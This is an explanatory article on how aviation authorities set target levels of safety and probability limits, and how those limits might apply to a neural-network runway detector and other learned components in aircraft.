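# Target Level of Safety for Machine-Learning Components in Aircraft

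## What a Target Level of Safety is, and what counts as unintended behaviour

A Target Level of Safety (TLOS, in some documents TLS) is the highest rate of a stated harmful event that an authority accepts for an aircraft function or a kind of operation. Consider a runway detector in which a camera in the aircraft's nose films the view ahead during the approach, a neural network marks the runway in each image, and further software works out where the aircraft is relative to it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes a visual landing guidance system, studied with the company Daedalean, among the use cases in its concept paper on machine learning. A detector like this will sometimes be wrong. It may miss a runway, mark one that is not there, or report an inaccurate position. A target helps determine how often such errors may occur before an authority should refuse to let the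 detector fly.

A target level of safety needs an event as well as a number. "Wrong one time in a million" could refer to images, landings or accidents, and these are very different rates. Suppose a camera takes ten images a second during a two-minute approach. That is 1,200 images, so one error per million images means an error on roughly one landing in 800. Most of those errors would do no harm, because the correct images around a single bad one outweigh it. A detector with a low error rate per image may still perform poorly per landing, or the reverse, depending on how its errors cluster and how the rest of the aircraft handles them.

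### Where the term is in use

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, gives the broadest definition of a target level of safety: "the level of risk which is considered acceptable in particular circumstances". The online glossary of ANAC, Brazil's aviation authority, reproduces this definition from ICAO's vocabulary in its *target level of safety* entry. The definition doesn't specify which event the risk refers to, the unit of measurement or the acceptable number, and different branches of aviation have specified these differently.

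Airspace planners use the term most literally. In airspace with reduced vertical separation, where airliners pass 1,000 feet above one another, regional agencies estimate the collision risk for ICAO and compare it with the target. They add a technical risk, which may not exceed 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour, to an operational risk. The Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM Risk Assessment in the Brisbane, Honiara, Melbourne, Nauru, and Port Moresby* (2024) gives estimates for 2023 traffic of 0.101 × 10⁻⁹ for the technical risk and 1.41 × 10⁻⁹ for the operational risk. The total is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, below the target of 5.0 × 10⁻⁹.

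Drone regulators also use the term. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) contains a risk assessment method, SORA, whose target covers only people and aircraft not involved in the drone's flight. The limit for people on the ground is one death per million flight hours. The limit for mid-air collisions is one per 10 million flight hours where pilots mostly avoid other aircraft by sight, and one per billion where air traffic control separates aircraft. The method uses these limits to derive how often the operator may lose control of the drone, which in turn determines how much evidence the operator must produce.

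Engineers who certify large aeroplanes mostly speak of a safety objective instead, which is the upper limit on the average probability of a single failure condition, set according to its severity. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft that results from one or more failures or errors and affects the aircraft or the people in it. One example is the crew following a wrong runway position at 200 feet. A 2018 ICAO conference paper uses a related term, "target risk". For airworthiness, it gives a target risk of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for aircraft system failure as a whole, with at most 10⁻⁹ for each system.

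Treating a TLOS as equivalent to a safety objective is useful but imprecise. An airspace target limits accidents, while a safety objective limits one aircraft state at a time, and that state may or may not lead to an accident. In an appendix to its advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) states explicitly that its numbers are not accident-rate goals. The circular is also the main source for the severity classes.

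### Severity and probability for large aeroplanes

In August 2024 the FAA amended the underlying regulation through *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule that standardises how manufacturers of transport-category aeroplanes assess their systems. The circular followed three days later and describes one acceptable way to comply. Its principle is that the worse the effect of a failure condition, the rarer the condition has to be. The classes, effects and probabilities in the table below come from the FAA, whose terms match EASA's. The last column is an invented illustration, since in a real project the class depends on the aircraft and on how the crew use the system.

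| Class | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Illustration with runway guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slight extra workload | On the order of 10⁻³ ("probable") | Guidance drops out in clear weather and the pilots land by eye |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or rise in workload, possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ ("remote") | Guidance drops out late in an approach through low cloud, and the crew must break off and set up another approach under pressure |
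| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too burdened to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | On the order of 10⁻⁷ ("extremely remote") | Guidance leads the aircraft low and to one side in poor visibility, and the crew recover close to the ground |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | On the order of 10⁻⁹ ("extremely improbable") | An automatic landing follows a false position and the aeroplane crashes beside the runway |

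A fifth class, for conditions with no effect on safety, has no probability limit. For minor conditions, the FAA gives the figure only as a reference and does not require a calculation. For more severe conditions, "on the order of" means that a result can still pass at up to twice the limit if the condition is major, and up to three times the limit if it is hazardous or catastrophic. The 10⁻⁹ figure originated in the certification of Concorde, which bears on how strict the target should be.

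"Average probability per flight hour" means the number of times engineers predict the condition to occur over the whole life of every aeroplane of the type, divided by the total hours those aeroplanes will fly. This average could make a runway detector look safer than it is, because the detector matters only in the last minutes of a flight. If it misleads the crew on one landing in 10 million and each flight lasts ten hours, the average is 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times lower than the limit for a hazardous condition. Under the FAA's method, when a condition can arise only in a certain phase of flight, the applicant instead computes the probability per flight and divides it by one hour, whatever the flight's real duration. The detector's figure is then 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is right at the limit.

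Besides meeting the 10⁻⁹ limit, a design must ensure that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophic condition. The FAA also considers a calculation that meets the limit insufficient if experience indicates that the condition can still happen.

### From a function to a number and a grade

Engineers start with a functional hazard assessment, in which they identify what the aircraft and its systems have to do and ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. They do this before the design is fixed, so the questions concern the function rather than the technology. This makes the assessment easier to apply to machine learning than one might expect. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change of wind that can push a landing aircraft into the ground. Its software may be complicated, but its potential failures reduce to false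 alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict. The same list fits a runway detector, which can report a runway that is not there, give the wrong position for a runway, or miss a runway.

Each failure condition then gets a severity class, which depends heavily on the system's context. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a NASA Ames Research Center paper, Pai (2025) considers a network that recognises No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the crew if they are heading into a closed area. Losing the alert and getting a wrong one both count as minor, with an objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour, because the pilots are looking for the signs themselves and the alert only supplements their lookout. Pai's analysis excludes the system's ability to brake automatically. Including that function would require reassessing the severity, even if the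 network were unchanged.

Engineers then commonly draw a fault tree to show how the failure condition could arise. The condition is at the top, and the events that could cause it are below, joined by logical gates. The probabilities of rare events approximately add when any one of them is enough, and multiply when all must happen together, provided the events are independent. Engineers can work up the tree to calculate the probability of the failure condition, or down it to divide the safety objective into shares for the parts.

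Suppose the crew may follow a wrong position from the runway detector on no more than one landing in 10 million, and a comparison with satellite navigation catches all but one in a thousand wrong positions. The detector could then give a wrong position on up to one landing in 10,000, since 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷. These figures are invented, but the reasoning is standard, and it shows how a very strict target for the aircraft can become a moderate one for a component. The multiplication is valid only if the detector and the comparison fail independently. If both depend on the same faulty record of where the runway is, they can go wrong together. The FAA therefore counts a set of failures as a single failure unless they can be shown to be independent.

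A fault-tree example in the same circular combines the failures of two parts. One part fails at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and can stay broken unnoticed for 1,000 hours, so its probability of being broken is 4 × 10⁻³. The other fails at 10⁻⁷ per hour over a flight of 2.5 hours, which gives a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. Multiplied together, these give 1.0 × 10⁻⁹, in line with the limit for a catastrophic condition. The FAA still marks the combination as non-compliant because a separate rule limits the probability of the hidden failure to 10⁻³.

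This arithmetic works for parts that wear, crack or burn out and have known failure data, but not for design mistakes. If a programmer confuses feet with metres, for example, the fault has no hourly failure rate. Engineers can find such mistakes in simple systems by testing every case. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing is impossible or impractical for complex systems, and lets applicants rely on development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. A function's development assurance level (DAL) specifies how much of this work it needs. The levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, through B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor, to E for no effect on safety.

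A safety objective and a DAL are both set from the same severity class, but engineers meet them with different kinds of evidence. Suppose the functional hazard assessment rates a misleading runway position as hazardous. The function then gets an objective of 10⁻⁷ and a DAL of B. Engineers can use failure rates from service to show that the camera's power supply meets the objective. For the conventional software that draws the guidance on the display, they meet the DAL by showing that they wrote down the requirements, checked them, traced the code to them and tested it. They do not compute a failure probability for that software, and Pai points out that the prevailing software guidelines deliberately avoid the concept. Meeting level B therefore does not guarantee 10⁻⁷, and those guidelines contain no table for converting between the two.

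A trained network is hard to classify. It runs as software, which suggests that it needs only a DAL, but its developers measure its quality as an error rate, which is natural to compare with a numerical objective. Pai expects authorities to require both a DAL and a numerical objective, while other specialists would leave out the numerical objective.

### Model, component and operating conditions

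The distinction between a learned model and a learned component matters when assigning a safety objective or a DAL. A learned model is the function f that training produces. It maps every input x, here an image, to an output y, here the outline of a runway or the answer that there is none. A learned component is the model together with the hardware, software, and input and output processing it needs to run. The aircraft interacts only with the component, and Pai assigns the DAL and the safety objective to the component as one unit.

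Whether a missed detection counts as an error depends on the processing around the model. In Pai's taxiing example, the component collects the network's outputs for twelve successive images and confirms a sign only when enough of them contain a detection. One miss then has no effect outside the component, but several misses among the twelve do. Because the images are taken moments apart, whatever causes one miss may well cause the next. A runway detector with the same kind of confirmation step would behave the same way. The model's per-image miss probability is the chance that it overlooks an object present in a single image. Estimating the component's chance of losing runway guidance on an approach from that probability requires an argument about how errors in successive images are correlated.

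Both quantities depend on what the camera sees, so the component needs an operational design domain (ODD), which lists the conditions under which it is specified to work and, ideally, how often each occurs. The ODD for a runway detector might cover paved runways with standard markings, daylight, visibility above five kilometres, an approach angle near three degrees, and a clean lens. The frequencies are easy to forget, but they affect the error rate. If the detector has trouble with wet runways, its error rate over a year depends on the share of landings that are on wet runways, so it will differ between Bergen and Phoenix. Pai calls a careful description of these frequencies a key requirement when defining the ODD.

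In conventional engineering, the written requirements would largely define what counts as unintended behaviour. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, uses the runway as an example of why written requirements cannot do this for machine learning. No text or formal model can capture every way a runway may look, given the range of weather, light and sensor quirks. Developers instead supply millions of images in the hope that the data will complete the specification. The ODD must therefore describe the operating conditions thoroughly enough, and someone must show that the collected images represent those conditions. If either requirement is not met, the specification is incomplete.

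### Unintended behaviour

Regulators use the term "unintended behaviour" more often than they define it. The assessment process outlined in the FAA circular includes testing, where necessary, to find failures that could produce "intermittent behaviors, erroneous behaviors, or otherwise unintended behavior", but the circular's list of definitions has no entry for the term. EASA's concept paper on machine learning lists ensuring the "absence of 'unintended behaviour'" among the technology's main challenges. A definition that fits both uses is component output that departs from the component's intended function, whether or not any part has broken.

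The final clause matters most, because the established vocabulary mainly describes things that break. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part "no longer functions as intended", and notes that errors may cause failures but are not failures themselves. A detector that has never recognised a certain runway in evening light does not meet this definition, because it never worked in that case. It does fit the definition of a failure condition, which can result from errors as well as failures. The safety assessment can therefore include a network's mistakes at the top of the fault tree, but it has no agreed way to enter them at the bottom.

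Three sources of unintended behaviour deserve separate treatment, because the evidence that would rule each of them out is different.

An error can occur inside the ODD when, for example, the detector fails to mark a clearly visible runway on a clear, dry afternoon that meets every condition in the specification. This is a familiar shortcoming of machine learning, in which a model generalises imperfectly from its training images to new ones. Vidot and colleagues mention wrongly labelled or biased data and an inadequate learning process as causes. A tester can establish how often such errors occur, given enough fresh images that match the ODD and come with the true answers, though collecting enough may not be feasible when the error rate is very low.

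Behaviour outside the ODD is harder to count. Suppose snow has covered the airfield, the specification assumes bare pavement, and the detector marks a cleared road next to the field as the runway. A typical network returns some output for any image of the right format, whether or not the image falls within the ODD. Its developers never promised that the output would be accurate in snow. The aircraft needs the component to give no position in these conditions, or to flag it as unreliable, but the detector reports a false runway in the usual format. An error rate measured inside the ODD cannot be used to estimate how often this happens. A developer who writes a narrower ODD will usually get a lower error rate within it, but aircraft will also leave it more often.

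Unintended behaviour also includes functions that nobody specified. In an invented example, a network is required to locate the runway by its edges. During training it also learns to judge distance from the painted markings, because they lie the same distance from the start of the runway at every airport in the data. At an airport that has moved its markings during construction work, the network reports a position hundreds of metres off, with a high confidence score. Accuracy tests would have given no hint of the problem, since every output had been right until then, and trained networks are well known to learn shortcuts of this kind. In conventional software, traceability guards against hidden functions because every line of code must be linked to a requirement, and a line without one stands out. The individual weights of a network cannot be linked to requirements in this way. Vidot and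 colleagues conclude that the usual activities cannot guarantee the absence of unintended behaviour during operation, although they also survey methods that limit it or formally verify particular properties.

These cases can overlap. If the specification includes airports under construction, the wrong position is also an error inside the ODD, and a tester with the right images would have caught it. The cases differ in what a tester has to examine, which may be more images from the specified conditions, the boundary of those conditions, or what the network responds to.

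Any of the three sources can produce any of the three wrong outputs, but the outputs are not equally dangerous. If the network misses the runway, the crew loses guidance. They will notice this if the display makes it clear, and can then fly the approach another way. A false runway may look odd enough for a pilot or a cross-check to reject it. A wrong position with a high confidence score is the clearest example of misleading output, meaning a wrong output that the rest of the system treats as correct. Nothing prompts the crew to doubt it. The network also produces the confidence score, so a high score is not independent evidence that the position is correct.

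### Nothing has broken

Some faults in a learned component are ordinary hardware failures, such as a failed camera or a memory chip that corrupts a weight, and engineers analyse these with fault trees as they always have. But in each of the runway errors just described, the component gives a wrong answer even though the camera works and the processor computes exactly what it should.

Pai gives the reason in terms of the function f. A model that stops learning before it enters service is static, so the same input always gives the same output, and an input that gives a wrong output once will do so every time. Engineers call such errors systematic. Replacing the box with a new one does not remove the error, because the new box contains the same function. Every aircraft in the fleet has the fault from the day of delivery, but it appears only when the detector receives an image that triggers it.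 Installing a second copy of the detector as a backup does not help either, because both copies give the same wrong answer to the same image, and their agreement makes the answer look more trustworthy than it is.

Hardware differs on each of these points. Its failures occur at some point during a part's life, and the FAA has applicants assume a constant failure rate in their calculations for the years after early defects and before wear-out. Two well-separated power supplies rarely fail at the same time.

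A camera never takes exactly the same picture twice. The light changes or the aircraft is a metre higher, and the detector may respond differently to the slightly different image. A systematic error can therefore look random to the pilots, because the detector may miss a runway one day and find it the next. It is disputed whether this variation in the inputs is enough to justify a failure rate for the component.

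## How strict the target should be

Someone has to decide how often the aircraft function may go wrong, whether or not a learned component should have its own failure rate. Regulators and engineers set this limit by dividing up a historical accident rate, capping the risk to other people, matching the equipment that a new system replaces, or comparing the system with a human pilot. For the same runway detector, these methods can produce targets that differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

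### Where one in a billion comes from

According to the history in an appendix to the FAA's circular, the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic condition has a more modest basis than a finding about how much risk the public tolerates.

In the 1960s, while working on the standard for Concorde, the British Civil Aviation Authority put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours. It estimated that roughly 10 percent of those accidents resulted from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. It therefore reasoned that the combined probability of all system-related catastrophes should be below 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

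The Concorde standard gave no number for an individual catastrophic condition, because designers had to prevent any single failure, however improbable, from causing one. The authority considered the overall limit onerous and somewhat impractical to apply, since an applicant would have had to analyse every hazard on the aircraft and add up the results. It therefore assumed that an aeroplane has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions arising from its systems and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the value.

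The accident rate is the only observed figure in this derivation, and it is a round number. *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in the trade magazine *Vertical*, starts instead from a worldwide rate of roughly four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. Ten percent of that is four per 10 million hours, and the article presents the target of one per 10 million as a deliberate improvement. The two accounts reach 10⁻⁷ from accident rates that differ by a factor of four, so the derivation supports the target to within an order of magnitude at best.

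The remaining steps are conventions. The 10 percent was a rough estimate, and nobody counted the 100 conditions. With 1,000 conditions, the same budget would allow 10⁻¹⁰ each, and with 20 it would allow 5 × 10⁻⁹. The budget is split equally for convenience, even though some conditions cost far more to prevent than others. Tying the target to the accident rate of the day was a policy choice. If the authority had started from one severe accident per 10 million hours, the same steps would have led to a target of 10⁻¹⁰.

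The best argument for the 10⁻⁹ limit, and the FAA's reason for keeping it, is that aircraft designed under these rules have proved acceptably safe in service. This is a good argument for the whole method but a weaker one for the number, because the service record doesn't show how much of the safety came from the limit and how much from the ban on catastrophic single failures. The FAA also intends its probabilities to apply only to "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, and specialists disagree about whether a trained model's mistakes are among them.

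The limit is also weaker than it seems, because it applies to each failure condition separately and does not cap their sum. The website MathPages uses 10 million flight hours as a benchmark for an aeroplane model. Over that time, a condition at 10⁻⁹ per hour has one chance in 100 of occurring. If the model had 100 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, engineers should expect one catastrophe. A manufacturer that adds a runway detector adds new failure conditions, each with its own 10⁻⁹ allowance, and does not have to lower the allowance for any existing one.

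### Small aeroplanes

The same derivation gives a limit a thousand times looser for light aircraft. The FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011), a circular the agency still lists as active, starts from the rate of fatal accidents in restricted visibility due to operational and airframe-related causes. For single-engine aeroplanes under 6,000 pounds (about 2,700 kilograms), that rate is about one per 10,000 flight hours. The aeroplane's systems cause about 10 percent of these accidents, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. The FAA assumes ten potentially catastrophic conditions rather than 100, so each may have a probability of 10⁻⁶ per hour.

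Heavier aeroplanes have fewer fatal accidents per hour, so the FAA sets stricter limits for them. The table shows the highest average probability of a failure condition per flight hour that the FAA allows in each class, and the development assurance level (DAL) it typically expects of the primary system when that system's failure could be catastrophic. The limit for minor conditions is 10⁻³ in every class.

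| Class and typical aeroplane | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic | DAL for a catastrophic condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: one piston engine, up to 6,000 pounds | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | C |
| II: several piston engines, or turbine power, up to 6,000 pounds | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | C |
| III: piston or turbine power, over 6,000 pounds | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | B |
| IV: commuter aeroplanes | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ | A |

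The weight boundaries are flexible. A light aeroplane may get stricter values if it flies high, fast and far, or has considerably more than ten catastrophic conditions. For the lightest aeroplanes, the FAA counts docile handling and low stall speeds in their favour, because these give the pilot a better chance of coping with a failure.

The accident record is one reason for the looser limits, and cost is another. According to the FAA, most accidents, particularly in general aviation, result from pilots' decisions, often because the pilot has lost track of terrain or weather. Terrain and weather displays can prevent some of these accidents, but only if owners can afford them. The agency cites Capstone, a demonstration programme in Alaska in which new avionics reduced accident rates, and says such installations would have been too expensive without the relaxed classes.

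A looser target could save lives by making a safety device cheap enough for more owners to buy. In a hypothetical case, the accident rate is 10⁻⁴ per hour and a landing aid prevents 5 percent of those accidents, or 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the aid causes accidents of its own at 10⁻⁶ per hour, the net gain is 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour in every aeroplane that carries it. An aid that met a target of 10⁻⁹ would gain almost the full 5 × 10⁻⁶ but would be much more expensive. If 80 percent of owners would buy the cheaper aid and 20 percent the more expensive one, the average gain across the fleet would be 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ under the looser target, about three times the 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ under the stricter one.

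This argument holds only if there are many accidents to prevent. Airliners crash so rarely that a landing aid would prevent few accidents, and one that caused accidents at 10⁻⁶ per hour would almost certainly do more harm than good. The small-aeroplane limits therefore cannot simply be applied to large aeroplanes, but they may be a reason to introduce learned components in small aeroplanes first.

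### Risk to other people

The airspace and drone targets first limit harm to people, and requirements for the equipment come later. ICAO allows 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour where airliners pass each other with 1,000 feet of vertical separation. SORA, a drone method developed by the international regulators' group JARUS, allows one death on the ground per million flight hours.

These numbers apply to different events from the certification limits, even though they look comparable. The ICAO figure is five times the limit for one catastrophic condition, but a twentieth of the 10⁻⁷ from which the Concorde-era authority derived that limit. The 10⁻⁷ figure covered every catastrophe due to an aircraft's systems. A designer who simply picked the smallest exponent could choose a target for the wrong event.

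If the target limits the risk to people on the ground, the requirement for the equipment can vary with the area below. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one loss of control in 50 kills someone over a certain suburb. To stay within one death per million flight hours, the drone may go out of control at most once in 20,000 hours, since 10⁻⁶ / 0.02 = 5 × 10⁻⁵. If only one loss of control in 5,000 is fatal over farmland, the limit there is once in 200 hours. A learned component that picks emergency landing sites could therefore have a hundred times more room for error over the farmland, while the average risk of a death per flight hour stayed within the same limit.

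SORA's limits cover only people who are not involved in the drone's flight, so they can't be used to decide how much risk an airline passenger should accept. They also limit a rate, so if drone traffic doubles, the expected number of deaths doubles too, even if every operator still meets the target. An authority that wanted to cap yearly deaths would have to tighten the target as traffic grew.

### Matching the equipment it replaces

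If a runway detector takes over the work of existing landing equipment, it is natural to expect it to be at least as safe. Automatic landing is the closest precedent, because aircraft have used radio guidance to land in fog for decades. One of the two parts of its requirements is a safety assessment, which limits failures. The FAA notes that automatic landing systems may have failure conditions as severe as catastrophic, even though no regulation requires an aeroplane to carry such a system.

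The other part covers landings with all equipment working properly. Wind and small guidance errors scatter the touchdown points, so the manufacturer must show that the aircraft will touch down too early, too late or too far to one side no more than a set fraction of the time, usually about one in a million landings for each. Engineers check this mainly by simulating landings across a specified range of winds and other conditions, and they use flight tests to confirm that the simulation is realistic.

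This second part is useful for machine learning because it sets a numerical limit on bad outcomes when nothing has broken. An authority could set the same kind of limit for a detector, treating its position errors as another source of scatter. The analogy is weaker for large errors, because engineers have no good physical model of when a network will mistake a taxiway for the runway. They do have good physical models of how gusts push an aircraft off its path, and that scatter varies fairly smoothly with the wind.

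A detector must meet the same requirement in bad weather, even if that weather is rare. When an aeroplane is designed to land in fog, the FAA says the aeroplane's safety analysis should usually assign the fog a probability of one. If a detector gives a dangerous position on one foggy landing in 100,000, the relevant figure is then 10⁻⁵, even if fog affects only one landing in 100 and the average over all landings is 10⁻⁷.

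Two systems can be equally reliable but fail in different ways. Ground monitors shut down a radio landing beam that strays too far, and the cockpit shows that guidance is lost. A camera-based system with the same number of faults might more often give a plausible but wrong position. A fair comparison would therefore compare misleading outputs and losses of guidance separately.

Collision avoidance has its own relative measure, the risk ratio. To calculate it, analysts simulate a large set of encounters between aircraft, first without the system and then with it, and count the near mid-air collisions in each case. A near mid-air collision is usually defined as a pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

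Risk ratio = P(near collision with the system) / P(near collision without it)

If 100 encounters out of 1,000 end in a near collision without the system and 20 do with it, the ratio is 0.2. Analysts also distinguish near collisions the system failed to prevent from those it caused by sending an aircraft the wrong way. A system with a ratio of 0.2 could still make some harmless encounters dangerous.

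Suppose a learned traffic detector misses a fraction m of intruders, and the avoidance manoeuvre leaves a risk ratio of r for those it detects. If misses are no more common in dangerous encounters than in others, the risk ratio for the whole system is m + (1 − m)r. With invented values of m = 0.1 and r = 0.05, the result is 0.145, so a system that misses one intruder in ten would still remove more than 85 percent of the risk.

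In practice, the detector may well miss aircraft more often in dangerous encounters. An aircraft on a collision course at steady speed stays in nearly the same position in the camera's view and appears to grow only slowly at first, which makes it harder to detect than one crossing the scene. A target for the detector should therefore specify the encounters, and ideally how often each occurs. Converting the ratio into an absolute risk also requires an estimate of the collision rate without the system. If that rate were 5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, a ratio of 0.2 would reduce it to 10⁻⁷, SORA's limit where pilots avoid each other by sight.

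### As good as a pilot

The case for a human benchmark is that pilots do this work now and sometimes get it wrong. If a detector mistakes a taxiway for the runway less often than crews do, an authority that rejects it for missing a stricter target leaves passengers with the less reliable option. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* acknowledges in its guidance for large aeroplanes that even healthy, alert and well-trained crew members make errors. It also says accident analyses show that crew performance and error are significant factors in most accidents involving these aircraft.

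A share of accidents is not an error rate, though, because calculating a rate requires knowing how often pilots had the chance to make an error and how often they made one without an accident. Most errors have no significant effect on safety or are caught in the normal course of events, as EASA points out. Accident files contain few of these errors.

As an invented example, suppose crews make 100 million landings and line up with the wrong surface 1,000 times, correcting the mistake 990 times and landing on the wrong surface ten times. Their rate of perception error is 10⁻⁵ per landing, and their rate of wrong landings is 10⁻⁷. If the detector replaces only the crew's first look and a pilot can still correct it, 10⁻⁵ is a reasonable comparison. If the detector steers the aircraft and nobody checks it, it also takes over the correction and should be compared with 10⁻⁷. A manufacturer who used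 10⁻⁵ in that case would be allowing the detector 100 times as many wrong landings as crews make.

Measuring either rate would be hard. Crews in a simulator know they are being watched, and no simulator study could run enough landings to observe errors that occur at a rate of 10⁻⁷. Some operational records help. Airspace monitoring agencies estimate part of the collision risk from reports of aircraft flying at the wrong level, often because crews or controllers made mistakes. But those estimates depend on people noticing and reporting the deviations, and a departure from an assigned altitude is easier to define than a perception error that a pilot corrects within seconds.

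For certification, the FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew error. Instead, it asks whether the crew will recognise the indications and can act without excessive workload. If so, the analysis can assume that the crew's action succeeds. A safety assessment may therefore credit the pilot with a correction that always works, while the system under assessment has to meet a limit of one in 10 million. The comparison with human pilots is a fair reason to question a target that would keep out a system better than they are, but it cannot be used to set the target without a measured human error rate.

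### Advising and steering

The pilot's role affects the target more than most of these calculations do, because it determines the severity class. Suppose a detector outlines the runway on a display in clear weather, while both pilots can see the real runway through the windscreen. A wrong outline adds a little work and might reasonably count as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. If the same detector instead guides the autopilot during landings in fog, the crew has only seconds to react to a wrong position and cannot check it by looking outside. The condition could then be hazardous or catastrophic, with a limit of 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁹, so the same network's function must be 10,000 or a million times more reliable. Pai's taxiing alert counts as minor only because his analysis leaves out automatic braking.

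A manufacturer cannot obtain the easier class just by calling the output advisory. The FAA assesses whether a crew can cope by considering what information they receive, how complex the response is and how much time they have. The response must not jeopardise other safety tasks or demand exceptional skill or strength. The applicant must also consider what happens if the crew respond late or not at all, and may not use crew action as a substitute for proper system design.

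Critics of the minor classification object that pilots come to rely on such aids. A crew who have seen a correct outline on a thousand approaches may look outside less carefully on the next one. The classification depends on the crew looking outside, so an error that was minor when the aid entered service may no longer be minor five years later. Pilots' growing reliance on installed equipment was also one reason the FAA introduced its system safety rule for small aeroplanes in 1973.

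Supporters of the aids reply that pilots can rely on them and still be safer overall. Besides the Capstone programme, the FAA cites a study of glass cockpits, which have screens instead of separate dials. The study, by the Air Safety Foundation of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, concluded that aircraft with these cockpits had dramatically improved some aspects of general aviation safety, but that pilot training had to change with them.

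This evidence supports installing the aids, but it doesn't settle which severity class the failure condition belongs in. Accidents could fall overall even if pilots follow a wrong display when one appears. The technologies in those examples mostly presented terrain, weather and flight data, and an image detector may err in less familiar ways. A more direct test would let pilots fly many simulated approaches with correct outlines before showing them a false one. If a substantial share followed it towards the ground, the designers should give the condition a more severe class, regardless of any instruction in the manual about looking outside. The FAA already allows for simulator tests to confirm assumptions about crew response in complex situations.

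### From flight hours to landings and images

Engineers have to express the target in units that suit the component. For example, suppose an aeroplane's average flight lasts 2.5 hours and ends with one landing. If a misleading runway position is classed as hazardous, with a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, the limit per landing is 10⁻⁷ × 2.5 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, or one in 4 million.

That conversion would be right for a condition that could arise at any point in the flight. A wrong runway position matters only on the approach, so the FAA's one-hour rule applies and the limit becomes 10⁻⁷ per landing, or one in 10 million.

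There is no such fixed rule for converting a limit per landing into a limit per image. In the earlier example, an approach has 1,200 images and the limit is 10⁻⁷ per landing. If any single wrong image were enough to mislead the aircraft, and wrong images never occurred together, the probability of error for each image could be at most 10⁻⁷ / 1,200, or about 8 × 10⁻¹¹.

Suppose the component misleads the aircraft only after five wrong images in a row, and errors in different images are independent. The probability of such a run is roughly 1,200 × p⁵, where p is the probability of an error in one image. Setting this equal to 10⁻⁷ gives p ≈ 0.01, so the detector could be wrong on about one image in 100.

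If errors cluster completely, so that the detector is right on every image of an approach or wrong on all of them, the requirement of five in a row gives no protection. The fraction of wrong images then equals the fraction of bad landings, so p can be at most 10⁻⁷. The same target per landing therefore allows an error rate per image of about 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻², depending on how the component combines its images and how its errors cluster.

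## The case for giving the learned component its own failure rate

After an authority sets a failure limit for an aircraft function, it must still decide how much of that limit a learned component may use. One option is to treat the component like any other part: engineers place it in the fault tree, give it a share of the safety objective, and calculate from that share how often the model may be wrong on a single image. Developers then train towards an error rate derived from the aircraft's safety objective rather than from the performance of the latest network.

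Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, take this position for camera-based landing. Their hazard analysis, which they call notional, classifies an erroneous latitude as hazardous, with a limit of 10⁻⁷ per approach, and an undetected runway as major, with a limit of 10⁻⁴ per approach. In their design the network only detects the runway, and conventional systems around it bound and monitor its output. Certifying the network then consists of following a development process that fits its DAL and computing its probability of failure over the ODD.

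Durand and colleagues compare this to qualifying hardware, which is judged by how the finished part performs. They do not want approval to depend on a network's internals, because there are too many architectures, and they change too quickly, for anyone to certify each one. A rule that admitted only interpretable models would also exclude more capable ones that could make flying safer.

### Why the fault tree needs an entry

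Fault trees normally leave out software errors, which development assurance is meant to address. This omission is hard to justify for a trained network. A detector can complete its whole development process and still miss one sign in ten, and its developers know this. Leaving the misses out of the tree amounts to giving them a probability of zero, so the calculation gives the same result for this detector as for one that misses one sign in a thousand.

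In *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*, Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024) tailored a safety assessment to what they describe as the low integrity and variable performance of machine learning. Pai built on their case study a year later and supplied most of the mathematics.

It may seem odd to give a probability of failure to a static network, which always returns the same answer to the same image. Pai locates the probability in the inputs. Each image in the ODD has some chance of occurring, and the network is either right or wrong about it. The probability of failure is the total probability of the images it gets wrong:

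P(failure) = Σ 1(x) × P(x)

The sum runs over all images x. P(x) is the probability that image x occurs, and 1(x) equals 1 if the network is wrong about x and 0 if it is right.

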